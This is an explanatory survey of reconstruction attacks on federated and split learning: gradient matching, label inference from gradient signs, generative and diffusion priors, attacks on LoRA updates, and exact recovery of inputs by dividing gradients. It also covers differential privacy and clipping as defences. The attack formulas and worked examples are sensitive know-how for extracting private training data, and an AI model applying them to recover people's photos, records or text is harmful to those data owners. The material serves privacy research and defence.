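# Reconstruction attacks on federated and split learning, and whether noisy labels or perturbed data stop them

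## How federated and split learning work, and what an attacker sees

Federated learning and split learning are two ways of training a machine-learning model on data that several owners hold and do not want to share. The data, such as photographs, hospital records or typed messages, stays with its owners, and the parties exchange only by-products of training. These are gradients or model parameters in federated learning, and the intermediate values of a neural network in split learning. A reconstruction attack works back from these by-products to the private inputs or labels. The usual defence is to add noise, and how well this works depends a good deal on what the attacker receives.

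A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another using adjustable parameters. The network is trained on examples, each with an input (say, an X-ray) and a label (the diagnosis). The loss measures how far the network's prediction is from the label, and the gradient is the list of the loss's slopes, one for each parameter. A training step computes the gradient on a small group of examples, called a batch, and adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation computes the slopes layer by layer, from the last layer to the first.

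### One step of federated learning

The term comes from a group at Google. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, had mobile phones in mind, with their stores of photos and typed text. The phones are the clients, the parties that hold private data, and a central server coordinates them. In each round the server picks some of the clients at random and sends them the current parameters, w. In the simplest version, FedSGD, client k computes gₖ, the average gradient over its own nₖ examples, and sends it back. The server then combines the gradients, giving more weight to clients with more data:

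wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η Σₖ (nₖ/n) gₖ

Here n is the total number of examples and η is the step size.

Sending a gradient after every step is slow over a phone connection, so in FedAvg, the group's main proposal, each client takes many steps before it replies. It goes through its nₖ examples E times in batches of size B, which takes E·nₖ/B steps, and returns the resulting model. For example, a client with 600 examples that makes five passes in batches of 50 takes 60 steps per round.

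A FedSGD server receives the exact gradient of a known function at a known point. A FedAvg server can subtract the model it sent from the model it got back, but the difference is a sum of many gradients at intermediate models it never received. *SoK* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of gradient leakage, measured the effect on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny colour photographs, with batches of four. On LPIPS, an error scale where lower means a closer match, an attack scored 0.019 after one local step and 0.252 after eight. Much of the attack literature nevertheless assumes FedSGD, and *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) noted that whether its results carry over to working systems was still in dispute.

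It was clear from the start that a gradient can reveal a client's data. In a footnote, McMahan and colleagues considered a model whose inputs are word counts. Its gradient is non-zero only for words that occur in the client's text, so the server can read off which words the user typed. They expected dense image networks to be harder to attack, but not safe. They also pointed out that an update never contains more information than the raw data, but this limit offers little protection because an update could still contain all of that information.

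### One step of split learning

In split learning, the client keeps the first few layers of the network and the server keeps the rest. The boundary between them is the cut layer. *Split learning for health* (Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues, 2018) proposed several such arrangements for hospitals that could not pool patient records. In each training step, the client runs an input x through its layers and sends the server the cut-layer activations, z = f_c(x), which many papers call smashed data (notation from Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues, 2025, *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning*). The server finishes the prediction, computes the loss L, updates its own layers and sends back ∂L/∂z, the slope of the loss with respect to each activation. The client uses this gradient to continue backpropagation through its own layers.

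Split learning is attractive partly because it can require much less computation from each client. Vepakomma and colleagues report that training a CIFAR-10 classifier with 100 clients took 0.15 teraflops per client under split learning and 29.4 under federated learning. Which method transfers less data can depend on the number of clients. On a different neural network, split learning transferred 6 gigabytes per client with 100 clients, compared with 3 for federated learning. With 500 clients, split learning transferred 1.2 gigabytes per client and federated learning 2.4.

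Split learning arrangements differ mainly in whether the client shares its labels with the server. In the vanilla arrangement, the client sends its labels along with the activations because the server needs them to compute the loss. For cases where the label itself is secret, such as a disease status, Vepakomma and colleagues suggest a U-shaped network, in which the client holds the first and last layers and the server holds only the middle ones. The server passes its output back to the client, which computes the loss without sharing the labels and starts backpropagation. The server still receives some information about the labels, because the gradient the client sends back to it depends on them.

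Two-party split learning suits organisations that hold different data about the same people. *Label Leakage and Protection in Two-party Split Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a media platform that shows a company's advertisements. The platform has records of what each user viewed, while the company knows which users went on to buy. Before training, they use a cryptographic protocol to identify the users they share. The platform then runs the model's first layers on its features, and the company finishes the computation with its labels. An attacking company (the label party) may try to reconstruct the features from the activations, and an attacking platform (the feature party) may try to infer the labels from the returned gradients.

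| Arrangement | Who holds the inputs | Who holds the labels | What the server or label party receives | What the client or feature party receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedSGD | Client | Client | Gradient of every parameter | Whole current model |
| FedAvg | Client | Client | Model after many local steps | Whole current model |
| Split, labels shared | Client | Client and server | Cut-layer activations and labels | Returned gradient |
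| Split, U-shaped | Client | Client | Cut-layer activations; gradient from the client's last layers | Output of the server's layers; returned gradient |
| Split, two-party | Feature party | Label party | Cut-layer activations | Returned gradient for each example |

In the two-party arrangement in the last row, the feature party receives a separate gradient for every example in the batch and knows whose example each one is, whereas a federated gradient is normally an average over many examples. This limits how the label party can defend itself. Li and colleagues point out that it cannot average or shuffle the gradients before sending them, because the feature party needs each one matched to its example to train its layers.

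### What attackers do and what they know

A passive attacker, which many papers call honest-but-curious, follows the protocol and only analyses what it receives. An active attacker alters the model or the messages to make clients leak more. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, describe a server that changes the architecture or the parameters it sends out. Shi, Kotevska and colleagues (2024), in *Dealing Doubt*, add servers that send different models to different clients, or that enrol fake clients to help isolate a victim. In split learning, according to Khan and Michalas (2025), in *Oops!... They Stole it Again*, a compromised server can tamper with model parameters or labels, and a malicious client can tamper with the intermediate outputs it sends.

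Researchers disagree about how seriously to take active servers. Du and colleagues think it is excessive to assume one, since a client could notice a strange layer at the front of its model, and Guo and colleagues also regard such attacks as easy to detect. But Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025), who reviewed 107 publications on gradient inversion (the reconstruction of training data from a shared gradient or update) in *SoK*, conclude that newer attacks use modifications that are hard to detect and that clients lack good defences against them. Detection also requires clients to inspect every model they receive. Guo and colleagues recommend such checks, which suggests that they should not be assumed to happen already.

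Attackers also differ in their prior, which is what they know about the data beforehand. The prior may be only that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours. It may also be a surrogate dataset, such as a public collection of faces, on which the attacker can train a generative model that produces only plausible faces. *SoK* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of ten reconstruction attacks, distinguishes data from a similar distribution (faces in general) from data from the same distribution (other pictures of the same person). Data from the same distribution helps the attacker far more, and may account for the striking reconstructions in some papers.

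Du and colleagues rank assumptions by how easily a real server could satisfy them. The easiest are access to the gradient, the model and the number of examples, which any federated server has or can readily get. Generic priors come next, followed by knowledge of the data distribution, of the client's training settings (such as its step size), and of the averages and variances that some networks compute over each batch. Active interference is the hardest. A server that satisfies a harder assumption does not necessarily satisfy the easier ones. For example, an active server may not know the client's step size.

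The last difference between federated and split learning is how much the server knows about the client's network. A federated server knows the whole network because it distributed it. A split-learning server need not know the client's layers, and in the setting of Li and colleagues, neither party knows even the architecture of the other's part. An attacker who cannot compute the client's function f_c cannot use the most direct attack on activations, which searches for an input x̃ whose activations f_c(x̃) match the z that the client sent. The attacker has to find a substitute for f_c first.

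### Measures of success

Most experiments use images and score a reconstruction by comparing it with the original. Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between pixel values. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, puts MSE on a logarithmic scale. For pixel values between 0 and 1, it equals −10·log₁₀(MSE) decibels, so an MSE of 0.01 gives 20 decibels and an MSE of 0.001 gives 30. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares brightness, contrast and pattern within small windows, and reaches 1 for identical images. LPIPS runs both images through a trained neural network and measures the distance between the network's internal representations of them. Better reconstructions have higher PSNR and SSIM, and lower MSE and LPIPS.

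None of these measures harm directly. Carletti and colleagues warn that image-similarity scores often underestimate the privacy risk of an approximate reconstruction, since a blurred face may score badly and still be recognisable. The scores can also overstate the risk. Du and colleagues show reconstructions of clocks that keep the outline but lose the time on the dial. If the time was the secret, the attack failed, even if the images look similar overall. Image identifiability precision comes closer to measuring privacy risk. It counts how often the nearest match to a reconstruction, among a set of candidate images, is the true original.

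Shi and colleagues observe that papers generally count an attack as successful if it recovers at least one image from the batch. By that measure, an attack that recovers exactly one image from every batch of 64 succeeds 100% of the time while recovering 1.6% of the data. Wen and colleagues propose reporting closeness alongside coverage, which is the share of the private dataset that is the nearest match to at least one reconstruction. They tested an attack called DeepDream, which targets trained face-recognition models rather than gradients. When the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images, average SSIM rose from 0.08 to 0.35, indicating closer matches, but coverage fell from 100% to 7%. The reconstructions resembled only a small set of training images, and a larger training set makes it easier to find a fairly close match by chance.

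Labels need different measures. Label accuracy, the share of labels the attacker guesses correctly, is misleading when one label is rare. Li and colleagues note that fewer than 30% of users who see an advertisement typically go on to buy, so an attacker who knows nothing can guess "no purchase" every time and be right for more than 70% of them. They use the area under the ROC curve (AUC) instead. The attacker gives each example a score, and the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 means the scores are no better than chance, and 1 means they separate the two classes perfectly.

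Many papers report an attack success rate, the share of targets whose reconstruction passes some threshold. These rates are not comparable across papers, because the papers use different thresholds and differ in nearly every other respect. Du and colleagues treat a reconstruction with an LPIPS above 0.1 as unrecognisable. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, one attack scored 0.123 after two local steps, which is a failure by that standard, yet they describe two steps as still vulnerable to reconstruction. The choice of network can matter as much as the threshold. Guo and colleagues found that an attack on a single image did worse against the ResNet-50 image network than the same attack did on batches of 64 images against the smaller ResNet-18.

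All of these scores require the original data, which a real attacker does not have. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing gradient attacks can produce wrong reconstructions, with no built-in way to tell them from right ones. A person can judge whether a picture looks plausible, but doing so for a row of numbers in a table is much harder. The published scores may therefore overstate what an attacker could confidently use.

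If reconstructions get worse after a client adds noise as a defence, the noise may have removed the information, or the attack may have been too weak to use what was left. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Data Reconstruction Attacks and Defenses* that earlier experiments could not distinguish these two explanations. Differential privacy avoids this problem because its guarantee does not depend on any particular attack.

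### Differential privacy, clipping and noise

Differential privacy (DP) is a property of a randomised procedure, such as a training run that adds noise. Take two datasets, d and d′, that differ only in that one of them contains a certain record and the other does not. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, state the condition as follows. A procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

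Pr(M(d) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(M(d′) ∈ S) + δ

Whoever sees the output can therefore learn only a limited amount about whether the record was there, and the parameter ε (epsilon) sets that limit. At ε = 0.1 the presence of a record can raise the probability of any outcome by a factor of about 1.1, at ε = 1 by a factor of 2.7, and at ε = 8 by a factor of nearly 3,000. The parameter δ (delta) allows for a small chance that this bound fails, and Abadi and colleagues advise keeping it below one divided by the number of records. The guarantee holds whatever the attacker already knows, including a good prior, but deriving a limit on reconstruction from it takes a further argument.

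The standard way to train a network under DP has two parts. The first is clipping. For each example, the trainer computes the gradient g and replaces it by

g / max(1, ‖g‖/C)

where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient and C a fixed bound. With C = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size and a gradient of length 0.5 stays as it is. After clipping, adding or removing one example can shift the sum of the gradients by at most C. The trainer then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum, and divides by the number of examples to get a noisy average. This is the Gaussian mechanism, and choosing σ = √(2·ln(1.25/δ))/ε makes a single step (ε, δ)-private for ε below 1. For ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, σ comes to about 9.7. That is a great deal of noise next to one example's gradient and rather little next to the sum of several thousand that point in similar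 directions.

Both clipping and noise are necessary. Without clipping, one unusual example can change the sum by any amount, so no fixed amount of noise can hide its effect. Adding Gaussian noise to unclipped gradients may well defeat the attacks tested in an experiment, but it generally provides no DP guarantee.

Privacy loss also accumulates, since every training step releases more about the same data. Abadi and colleagues devised a way to calculate a tighter bound on the total loss. For 10,000 steps, each on a random 1% of the data, with σ = 4 and δ = 0.00001, their method gives a total ε of 1.26, where the best earlier theorem gave 9.34. The model and the noise were the same, so a reported ε depends on the method used to calculate it as well as on the noise.

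The privacy guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. If each photograph is a record, a client with a hundred photographs of the same face gets a much weaker guarantee than the stated ε implies, because the guarantee weakens as the number of related records grows. Federated systems can instead treat a client's entire contribution as one record, which gives more protection but requires more noise for the same ε.

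*A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy* (2025) distinguishes central, local and distributed models of differential privacy (DP) by whom the data owners trust. In central DP, clients send their true updates to a trusted party, which adds noise after combining them. In local DP, each client adds noise before anything leaves its device. Local DP reduces accuracy far more. If 10,000 clients each add as much noise as a trusted server would add once, the noise in the sum is 100 times larger, because independent noise grows with the square root of the number of sources. But central DP doesn't protect against an attacking server, because the server receives the clean updates before adding noise. It protects only against attackers who see just the aggregate or the finished model.

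Li and colleagues argue that DP does not suit two-party split learning, because it hides whether an example took part and both parties already know that. This objection holds for the central, aggregate form of DP. A local form can instead require that a message be almost equally likely whatever the private value is, which makes sense even for a single example. Label DP, for example, applies this requirement to labels alone.

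Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that hides each client's update from the server and reveals only the sum of the updates. Typically, clients add random masks that cancel out in the total. The protocol adds no noise to the sum, so the sum is exact and can still leak information. In distributed DP, each client adds a small share of the noise, and secure aggregation ensures that the server sees only the total, which contains the full amount of noise. Shi and colleagues find that secure aggregation generally withstands attacks by passive servers, but that active servers have bypassed it, even when it was combined with distributed DP.

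## Recovering inputs from gradients by search

A federated server has the network, its current parameters and the gradient g that a client sent. It can compute the gradient that a candidate image would have produced and compare it with g. The closer the two gradients are, the more likely the candidate resembles the client's image. Gradient matching uses this comparison to guide a search that starts from an image of random noise and keeps altering the image until its gradient matches g.

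### Matching gradients

Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, gave the method its standard form, usually called DLG. The attacker

1. fills a dummy input x̃ and a dummy label ỹ with random numbers;
2. runs them through the network and computes their gradient, ∇L(x̃, ỹ);
3. measures the squared distance between that gradient and g;
4. changes x̃ and ỹ slightly in the direction that shortens the distance, and goes back to step 2.

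In symbols, the attacker looks for the x̃ and ỹ that minimise

‖∇L(x̃, ỹ) − g‖²

The attack reverses ordinary training by adjusting the data while holding the parameters fixed. The distance in step 3 is calculated from slopes, so reducing it requires second derivatives, which are slopes of slopes. This makes most image networks awkward to attack, because their usual activation function, ReLU, consists of two straight pieces and its second derivative is zero wherever it exists. Zhu and colleagues therefore replaced ReLU with the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve, and removed the strides by which some layers skip over pixels. They also attacked networks with random parameters, before any training.

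Under those conditions, the attack reconstructed handwritten digits, house numbers, small colour photographs and faces with a mean squared error below 0.03, compared with above 0.2 for an earlier method based on a generative model. Batches were harder because an averaged gradient is the same whatever order the images come in. A batch of eight therefore has 40,320 equally good solutions, and the search keeps shifting between them. Changing one dummy image at a time, instead of the whole batch, made the search converge, though larger batches still needed more iterations.

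The same search works on text with one extra step, because a word can't be changed by a small amount. A language model first replaces each word or word fragment with an embedding, a list of numbers that it looks up in a table. Zhu and colleagues searched over embeddings, then replaced each one with the word whose table entry was nearest. They attacked BERT, a Google language model from 2018, on its usual training task of guessing the 15% of words that the trainer has hidden. They tried to recover three short passages from a conference website, starting each search from a string of unrelated words. After 20 iterations the phrase "annual conference" had appeared in one passage, and after 30 all three were readable and almost word for word, apart from capitals and some split words. McMahan and colleagues had noted that a server could learn which words a client typed, and this attack also recovers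 their order.

Three passages demonstrate the attack but don't establish a success rate. Du and colleagues add several reasons for caution about larger language models. Most text attacks target classifiers, whereas federated language models mainly learn to generate text, where the gradient accumulates word by word. Batches are also much larger. GPT-3, a 2020 model, trained on up to 3.2 million word fragments at a time. Reconstructions are also hard to score, because one that turns "mat" into "hat" gets nearly every letter right but loses the meaning.

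### Working out the labels first

DLG searches for the input and the label together, and it often settles on the wrong label. Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020), in *iDLG*, showed that no search for the label is necessary. A classifier turns its final outputs into probabilities p₁, p₂, and so on, one per class. With the standard cross-entropy loss, the slope of the loss with respect to output i is

pᵢ − 1 if i is the true class, and pᵢ if it is not.

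Suppose the network gives three classes the probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the third is correct. The slopes are then 0.2, 0.5 and −0.7. Only the true class has a negative slope, however good or bad the prediction.

The server receives the gradient of the last layer's weights rather than these slopes themselves. For class i, this gradient is the slope above multiplied by a, the list of activations that feed into the last layer. ReLU and sigmoid never produce negative activations, so only the true class's weights have negative gradients, and the attacker can identify the label from the signs. In 1,000 runs on each of three datasets, Zhao and colleagues got the label right every time, while DLG got it right in 89.9% of runs on handwritten digits, 83.3% on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and 79.1% on faces. Knowing the label also speeds up the search for the image. In one example,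 90 iterations gave about the same quality as 200 iterations of DLG.

The rule works only on the gradient of a single example. In a batch, each class's weights receive negative contributions from examples of that class and positive ones from all the others, and averaging can hide the negative sign. Yin, Mallya and colleagues (2021), in *See through Gradients*, found that the negative contributions are usually much larger in magnitude, so they tend to remain visible after averaging. Their method, GradInversion, finds the lowest entry in each class's weight gradient and, for a batch of K images, picks the K classes with the lowest values.

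This gives K different classes, so it fails whenever two images share a label. Yin and colleagues considered that unlikely in a random batch much smaller than the number of classes, which is 1,000 in ImageNet, a standard collection of full-size photographs. If all classes are equally common, about 97% of batches of 8 have no repeated label, but this falls to about 32% for batches of 48, the largest they attacked. Repeats would be even more likely with a real client, whose photographs may well be mostly of one class. According to Du and colleagues, later methods remove the assumption that labels don't repeat by estimating how many examples of each class a batch contains, and some can do so from an update that combines several batches.

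Since then, most research on reconstructing images has assumed that the attacker knows the labels. That is reasonable for a single image, but for a large batch it somewhat overstates what an attacker would know.

### Direction instead of distance

The networks that DLG attacked were small, smooth and untrained. Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020), in *Inverting Gradients*, wanted an attack on the networks people actually use, and changed the objective. The length of a gradient, they argue, mostly reflects how well the network already fits the example, while its direction carries information about what the example contains. So they compared directions only, and added a term that favours smooth images. With the label y known, the attacker looks for an image x̃, with pixel values between 0 and 1, that minimises

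1 − ⟨∇L(x̃, y), g⟩ / (‖∇L(x̃, y)‖ · ‖g‖) + α · TV(x̃)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, and equals 1 when they point the same way. TV, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. This penalises speckled images, and α sets the weight of the penalty. The search uses only the signs of the objective's slopes, a technique from research on adversarial examples (images altered to fool a classifier).

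Geiping and colleagues compared the old and new objectives on 100 CIFAR-10 images, with one image per gradient, and restarted the search 16 times for the old objective. The table gives the average PSNR in decibels.

| Network under attack | Squared distance | Cosine distance and smoothness |
|---|---|---|
| Small smooth network, untrained | 46.25 | 18.00 |
| Small smooth network, trained | 13.24 | 18.08 |
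| ResNet, untrained | 10.29 | 19.83 |
| ResNet, trained | 6.90 | 13.95 |

The squared distance gives a nearly perfect copy in the one case that resembles the 2019 experiments and does badly in the other three. The newer objective never gives a nearly perfect copy, but it works to some degree in all four. PSNR is a poor guide to the last row. Geiping and colleagues thought the reconstructions from the trained ResNet looked better than those from the untrained one, although they score almost 6 decibels lower.

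The attack also worked, though unevenly, on full-size ImageNet photographs and a trained ResNet-152, a very deep network. Two pictures of a fish called a tench were plainly recognisable, but the reconstruction of a black swan showed almost nothing usable. Details drifted towards what is typical of the class; one owl, for example, gained larger eyes. Several images were still recoverable from the averaged gradient of 100, though most of the batch stayed hidden. Recovering even a few images is enough to put a client with one compromising photograph at risk.

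An attacker does not always need to search. Geiping and colleagues proved that if a network has only fully connected layers, in which every input feeds every output, an attacker can calculate a single input exactly from the gradient. The search matters because most image networks start with convolutional layers instead.

### What a prior adds

Many different images can have almost the same gradient, and most of them look like static. The smoothness term is a weak prior that discards the static. Stronger priors restrict the search to images that look like photographs or faces, but it is then unclear how much of the result comes from the gradient and how much from the prior.

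GradInversion takes its prior from batch normalisation layers, which rescale the network's internal values using their average and variance over the batch. These layers also keep a running record of the averages and variances from training. Realistic images should produce values that match this record, so Yin and colleagues penalise a candidate batch by the distance between its averages and the recorded ones, plus the same distance for the variances, summed over all these layers.

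They also run several searches at once from different random starts. Convolutional networks respond in nearly the same way to an object wherever it is in the picture, so each run tends to put it in a slightly different place. The attack aligns the results, averages them, and pulls every run towards that average. With both additions, Yin and colleagues reported recovering detailed individual photographs of 224 × 224 pixels from batches of 8 to 48 on a ResNet-50, when others could recover only one image of that size. They introduced image identifiability precision to measure this recovery.

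The result depends heavily on the batch-normalisation statistics. Du and colleagues point out that clients need not upload them and that a designer can easily use another kind of layer.

A generative model gives a stronger prior. A generative adversarial network (GAN) contains a generator G, which turns a short list of random numbers z into a realistic image. The attacker adjusts z, rather than every pixel, until the gradient computed from G(z) matches g. Because z has far fewer values than the 150,528 in a 224 × 224 colour image, the search is much easier, and every candidate looks like a photograph. In the experiments of Du and colleagues, this approach degraded less than pixel search as images and batches grew.

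But a realistic image is not necessarily the client's. Guo and colleagues tested this with an attack called GGL, which searches over z with a generator trained on ImageNet. They replaced the client's gradient with random noise and gave the attack only the correct labels. It still produced plausible images of the right kind of object, so their content came almost entirely from the generator and the labels. When the private images came from CIFAR-100, which the generator was not trained on, the results did not even show the right kind of object. Du and colleagues found the same weakness when they used an ImageNet generator to try to reconstruct textures or cartoon-style guitars.

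Guo and colleagues also examined two other uses of a generator. The first keeps z fixed and adjusts the generator's parameters. This can recover the actual pixels, but in their tests it did so only when the client's network used sigmoid activations, which few current networks use. They attribute this to the sigmoid being almost linear over the range of values that occurred. The second trains a separate network to translate gradients into images. It needs an auxiliary dataset similar to the client's, and even then the images were poor. Carletti and colleagues found no systematic study of how similar the auxiliary dataset must be, so how widely all these attacks would work in practice remains uncertain.

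Diffusion models, which many image generators use, learn to remove noise from pictures step by step, so they can score how natural a candidate image looks. In *Exploring User-level Gradient Inversion with a Diffusion Prior*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) used one to try to recover a single representative face from a client's averaged gradient, rather than every photograph. The size of the search therefore doesn't depend on the batch size. Each client had 30 photographs of one celebrity, at 64 × 64 pixels. The network was an untrained ResNet-18, and the gradients had no added noise.

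Software detected a face in every reconstruction, compared with 3% for the basic version of the *Inverting Gradients* attack and 17% for that of a GAN-based attack. It is less clear whether the faces were the right ones. Their similarity to the user's photographs averaged 0.57, while the photographs' similarity to one another averaged 0.71. A classifier identified the correct gender in 71% of the reconstructions and the correct race in only 29%, compared with 94% and 89% for the original photographs. Much of the realism again seems to come from the prior.

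### Batch size, resolution and repeated labels

Du and colleagues prove that if a batch contains more pixel values than the gradient has entries, some other batch produces exactly the same gradient. Even a perfect search then cannot tell from the gradient alone which batch is real, though a prior may still help to choose between them. A ResNet-18 has about 11.7 million parameters, so this limit applies to batches of about 78 or more full-size ImageNet images.

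In practice the attacks stop working well much earlier. Du and colleagues tested four of them on a ResNet-18 with batches of 1 to 100 images, ranging from 32 × 32 to 512 × 512 pixels. The attacks worked well below about 64 × 64 pixels and 30 images per batch but were less successful beyond that, even though the client took only one step and shared its exact gradient.

To explain the decline, Guo and colleagues derive an upper bound on the reconstruction error that grows with the square root of the product of the batch size and the number of values in each image. Going from 32 to 224 pixels a side multiplies that part of the bound by 7, as much as a batch 49 times larger would. This fits their observation that resolution matters more than batch size. However, the proof assumes that the objective is strongly convex, meaning shaped like a bowl with one lowest point. Gradient matching on a deep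 network does not meet this assumption, as the different results from different random starts show, so the formula describes a tendency but is not guaranteed to hold.

Repeated labels hinder the attacker in a second way, even when the labels are known. Guo and colleagues attacked batches of four CIFAR-10 images. The PSNR of the reconstructions was 22.0 decibels when all four labels differed, 20.0 when two images shared a label, 18.4 when three did, and 14.0 when all four did. Images of the same class have similar gradients, so a search that relies on differences between gradients struggles to separate them. Experimenters often choose test batches without repeated labels, which makes their attacks look more effective than they would be against a client whose data comes mostly from one or two classes.

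A search can fail even when the gradient contains enough information to recover the image. Du and colleagues attacked GoogLeNet, an image network built from blocks, using its whole gradient, and got an LPIPS error of 0.205, above their threshold of 0.1. When they used only the gradient of the first block, about 2% of the parameters, the error fell to 0.088 because the smaller problem was easier to solve. The limits on batch size and resolution likewise reflect the attacks available in 2024 and 2025, and a better search could move them.

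Skip connections, which carry values past one or more layers and make deep networks easier to train, also help the attacker. In Du and colleagues' tests, removing even one could make a successful attack fail. Carletti and colleagues conclude that the most exposed setup is a ResNet, which has skip connections, trained by FedSGD on small batches. Most papers demonstrate their attacks in a similar setting.

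### Training stage and local steps

Most evidence suggests that gradients leak more early in training. Du and colleagues attacked nine networks over 100 rounds of training on CIFAR-10. For one of them, VGG-11, the PSNR of the reconstructed images started high but fell below 10 decibels by about round 15 and stayed there. Guo and colleagues' attack also did worse against trained networks, which they attribute to the gradients of different images growing more alike as the network learns. An attacker who has stored every round's messages can choose the early ones, so a well-trained final model does not protect a client that took part from the start.

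Several local steps are a more dependable obstacle, and most working federated systems use them. The server then sees only the total change and has to guess the steps that produced it. If it knows the client's step size, batch size and number of passes, it can imitate the client's training on its dummy images and match the final result instead of a single gradient. Guo and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100 with five passes in batches of 16. The attack reached 14.9 decibels when the server knew the settings, 12.2 when it guessed them wrongly, and 11.0 when it didn't imitate the training at all. They call even the best of these results unsatisfactory. Du and colleagues tested ten batches on CIFAR-10, which is very few for a client with thousands of images. Knowing the settings hardly helped there, as the LPIPS of a pixel search was about 0.14 with or without them.

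Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (2022) had already argued in *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* that earlier work on these attacks overstated the danger. Yin and several others on the team had themselves built one of these attacks, GradInversion. The team pointed out that earlier attacks assumed the client's batch-normalisation statistics stay fixed during training. In normal training these statistics change with every batch, and so do the gradients that depend on them. When a simulated client trained in the normal way, the *Inverting Gradients* attack produced nothing recognisable.

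Hatamizadeh and colleagues then built an attack that allows for the change. It estimates how the statistics move, uses the version of the global model that the client started from, and begins from an average chest X-ray instead of noise. They tried it on nine simulated hospitals training a ResNet-18 to detect COVID-19 in X-rays. Eight had between 8 and 512 images and used batches of 4 or 8, while the ninth trained on a single image in one step. Only the ninth hospital's image leaked. For the others, the reconstructions were less similar to the private images than the average X-ray the attack started from, even for a hospital with 8 images that took two steps per round. They deliberately used fairly small batches, and consider all nine clients more exposed than real ones, which would have more images and larger batches.

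In their experiments, reconstructions from round 90 looked sharper than those from early rounds, which seems to contradict the rule about early training. The two sets of experiments are not directly comparable, though, because their network had been pretrained on ImageNet and their attack uses batch-normalisation statistics that track the client's data. For hospitals with many images, the late reconstructions looked like real chest X-rays but none matched an actual patient's, so their sharpness did not make them more revealing.

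Newer evidence points the same way. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) covers image classification and object detection at present-day resolutions. It reports that modern networks designed for performance consistently resisted meaningful reconstruction, while some older or transitional designs were vulnerable under very restrictive assumptions. Du and colleagues likewise call the threat to practical systems limited, but at the same 2025 conference, Fan and colleagues presented an attack aimed at realistic federated settings. The studies that found little leakage also mostly tested passive servers, so they provide little evidence about active ones.

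### Low-rank updates

Many clients now fine-tune a large pre-trained model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead of training a whole network. LoRA freezes each weight matrix and learns a small correction, the product of two thin matrices. For a 384 × 384 matrix and a rank of 16, the correction has 12,288 trainable parameters, compared with 147,456 in the full matrix. The server therefore receives a much shorter gradient, which ought to make reconstruction harder.

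Guo and colleagues attacked vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and process them much as a language model processes words. Using only the LoRA gradients, they recovered small images from CIFAR and a celebrity-face dataset fairly well, but failed on full-resolution ImageNet images. Smaller pre-trained models leaked less, possibly because their LoRA corrections have fewer parameters.

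Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, traced part of the difficulty to positional embeddings, the lists of numbers a vision transformer adds to image patches to mark where each one belongs. LoRA normally freezes these embeddings, so their gradient never reaches the server, and attacks tend to return the right patches in the wrong places. Badiya and colleagues had the server specify a slightly different network, with trainable positional embeddings in every layer. The client then sends back their gradients too, and the attacker uses these to arrange the patches.

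With a GAN prior, a single CIFAR-10 image per gradient and one local step, the extra embeddings raised average PSNR from 15.8 to 25.9 decibels and SSIM from 0.34 to 0.79. On 128 × 128-pixel faces, PSNR rose from 11.7 to 19.5 decibels. Lowering the rank to 16 did little to protect the client, as the extra embeddings still added 10.7 decibels. These averages come from ten users, with three reconstructions of each image. The generators were trained on pictures similar to the private ones, so the earlier doubts about priors apply here too. But the prior was the same with and without the extra embeddings, so the improvement must come from the gradients.

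Badiya and colleagues stretch the term "honest-but-curious" when they apply it to their server. The server announces the network openly, follows the protocol and plants no malicious parameters, but it chose the design so that clients would leak more, which is what an active attacker does. Clients would still find the change hard to object to. It adds only 0.016% to the computation, and the researchers report that it improves the model's accuracy, which gives a plausible reason for including it. Checks that look for strange layers might well let it through.

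Larger batches and multiple local steps still limited the attack. The extra embeddings raised PSNR from 12.1 to 21.0 decibels with batches of four images, but by much less with batches of 16 or 32. When each client held 16 images and took two to eight local steps, the improved attack reached only 13.1 to 13.6 decibels, up from about 11.

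## Recovering inputs from gradients by exact calculation

The search used in gradient matching can converge on the wrong image. If a network begins with a fully connected layer, the attacker can often calculate the input by division instead. The result is exact for a single example. In a batch, the examples' gradients are combined, so the attacker must first separate them.

### Dividing one gradient by another

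A neuron in a fully connected layer multiplies each input value by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant called the bias:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Let c be the slope of the loss with respect to z. Raising the weight wⱼ by a tiny amount raises z by xⱼ times that amount, so the slope with respect to wⱼ is c·xⱼ. Raising the bias raises z by the same amount, so the slope with respect to b is just c. Therefore

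∂L/∂w = c·x and ∂L/∂b = c, so x = (∂L/∂w) / (∂L/∂b)

Suppose the client's record is (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) and c is −0.4. The client sends a weight gradient of (−0.08, −0.20, −0.36) and a bias gradient of −0.4, and dividing the first by the second recovers (0.2, 0.5, 0.9). The server doesn't need to know c beforehand because it cancels in the division. The label and all the later layers affect c, so a false label would change both gradients but not their ratio. Noise added to the gradients does distort the ratio, most of all when c is close to zero.

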